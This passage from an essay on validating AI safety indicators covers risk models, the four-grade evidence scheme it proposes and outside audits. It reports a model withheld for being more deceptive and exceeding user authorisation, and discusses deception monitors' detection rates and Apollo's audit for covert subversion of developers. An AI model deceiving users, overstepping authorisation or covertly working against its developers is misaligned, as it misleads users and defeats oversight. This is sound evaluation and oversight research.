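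Evidence short of a catastrophe can refute many of the assumptions behind a substitute, so the sceptic's third premise, that only outcomes can test them, is too strong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that employees using a long-running model had seen new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, which was enough to show that the tests were incomplete.

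Researchers can also check whether an indicator predicts severe harms as well as it predicts milder ones. Suppose that a bad reading is associated with eight times as many lies, four times as many unauthorised logins and twice as many thefts of data. The indicator seems to predict less well as the harm gets worse, so we should doubt that it predicts catastrophe. If the ratio stayed at eight, we would have more reason to trust it. We would still have to extrapolate to catastrophe, as we do whenever we apply past evidence to something new, but this extrapolation is difficult because it has to go so far.

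Collman and colleagues' criticism that a list of known dangers may be incomplete and unrepresentative of the dangers it omits is harder to answer here. They also point out that several abilities might each be enough to cause the same harm. Expert knowledge of biology might enable someone to make a pathogen, but so might an AI model that can learn any skill quickly. An indicator of biological knowledge could pass every test on the first route and still fail to detect the second.

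AI systems change too fast to validate indicators of rare outcomes, but not indicators of common ones. OpenAI could check its forecasts of chat misbehaviour within weeks of release. In the earlier example of attacks on critical infrastructure, validation required 466 system-years of evidence, but releasing a new model every two months limited the evidence to four system-years. Under the same assumptions, yearly releases would raise that limit only to 24. Slower releases are therefore useful for measuring minor harms and fixing problems, but they would not provide enough evidence to validate predictions of such rare attacks.

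The argument succeeds against the claim that an indicator tracks the rate of catastrophes, but it doesn't show what developers should do, because people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about who has the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless there are convincing arguments to the contrary, so weak evidence counts against release. Jackson and colleagues aim for information good enough to make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, which leaves more room to proceed.

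### Testing parts of a risk model

The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper identified several ways to test a risk model without a catastrophe, but it did not settle which standards are both achievable and sufficient.

Partial validation checks one component at a time. The paper suggests comparing a model's estimates with the results of randomised trials before using those results to update the model. The order matters because a model that already includes a trial's result will naturally agree with it. Developers and evaluators also study how much AI helps novice hackers, and the results could be used to test links in a cyber risk model in the same way.

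The paper also proposes checking whether the model's conclusions hold when its inputs change. It suggests sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, and Shapley values, which divide a result among its causes by averaging what each cause adds over every possible order of introducing them.

The invented ransomware scenario from the discussion of causal models can illustrate this. Without AI, expected damage was $30 million a year. Suppose that two panels disagree about how much AI changes two of the inputs:

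| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group each year, up from 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Probability of installing malware, up from 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Increase in yearly damage | $60 million | $26.3 million |
| Part due to more attempts | $22.5 million | $9.4 million |
| Part due to better malware | $37.5 million | $16.9 million |

For Panel A, better malware adds $30 million if we introduce it first and $45 million if we introduce it after the extra attempts, so its Shapley value is the average, $37.5 million. The panels' estimates of the total increase differ by more than a factor of two, but both attribute more of the increase to better malware than to the extra attempts. A defender could reasonably start with malware, although both panels may have overestimated AI's skill with it.

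Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model can be good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first but not for enforcing a limit on total risk.

Workshop participants also generally wanted new evidence, not just fixed dates, to prompt modellers to recheck their recorded assumptions. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a similar trigger. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for extra training that uses over 10% of the original computing power. Once a developer exceeds those allowances, it has to prepare a new safety case. Validation would then have an expiry condition, which seems right for systems that change this often.

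### Four grades of validation

OpenAI hopes standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could define evidence quality with a set of grades, much as health agencies grade surrogate endpoints. The grades below are a synthesis of the evidence on validation and don't come from an existing standard.

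| Grade | What an auditor could attest | Decision it could support | Do current AI indicators reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable measurement | Repeated tests agree, and the error rates are known for this model | Investigating or withholding a model whose reading gets worse | Yes, some monitors |
| Tested causal link | In an experiment, worse readings made a step towards harm more likely | Choosing which step to protect | No clear example |
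| Minor harms forecast | Forecasts registered in advance matched later counts of a named harm | Planning monitoring or limiting a release because of that harm | Partly, for chat |
| Catastrophes predicted | Systems with worse readings had more catastrophes | Accepting a model's catastrophic risk because its reading is good | No |

An indicator can skip a grade. A simulation might forecast lies accurately although nobody knows what causes them.

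Reliable measurement is enough for some important decisions. According to thezvi, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. The company didn't need to know how deception relates to catastrophe, because a model that misleads users about its work is already a worse product. OpenAI would need much stronger evidence to argue that a model with a good score is safe.

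Even this grade takes work to check. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that its deception monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations. To confirm a figure like that to within five percentage points, an auditor would need about 207 deceptive conversations. If 2% of conversations are deceptive, the auditor would have to read about 10,000 randomly sampled conversations to find that many. Planting artificial cases would take less work but be less realistic. The auditor would also have to repeat the check for each new model.

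An indicator can reach the next grade only if researchers test its link to harm and the result supports that link. The trial of novices doing laboratory work is the closest example, but it doesn't qualify because it couldn't establish whether AI helped people complete the core tasks. It also compared people with and without AI, whereas testing a benchmark would require comparing AI models with different scores. If people did no better with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one, the benchmark would be a poor indicator for the laboratory step, even if both models helped.

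OpenAI's deployment simulation only partly meets the standard for forecasting minor harms, because its registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming no change. An auditor could confirm when the company registered the forecasts, recount the outcomes and independently grade a sample. Those checks would justify some trust in the next forecast of lies in chat, but they would not justify giving an agent access to a bank's systems.

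Unauthorised access by agents would be a more relevant harm to forecast. Forecasting it would require reports that record the model, the safeguards and the amount of use, and that distinguish independent incidents from copies of the same one. Companies may be reluctant to give such reports to regulators. Workshop participants suggested a trusted third party modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because of similar reluctance. With enough independent incidents, researchers could validate an indicator of unauthorised access, but not one of catastrophe.

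No indicator can reach the highest grade for catastrophe unless several catastrophes happen. Regulators should therefore not require that grade for an indicator used as a warning. But they should reject any claim that a good reading alone shows a model's catastrophic risk is acceptably low. A developer who claims the risk is that low needs other support, such as limits on what the model can access.

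### What auditors are checking now

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims concern OpenAI's models and monitors, so Apollo could confirm all four without showing that any indicator predicts catastrophe.

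The terms also limit what readers can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Workshop participants were also concerned about independence and said that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it also provides services.

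The claim that models have not attempted subversion is especially hard to confirm. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen tasks, finds no attempts, and would detect a share s of them, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

3 / (ns)

If Apollo checked 10,000 tasks and could detect half of all attempts, the limit would be 0.06%, or up to 600 attempts in a million tasks. Apollo could lower the limit by checking more tasks, but only if it knew the share of attempts it detects (s), which it would have to estimate from planted examples.
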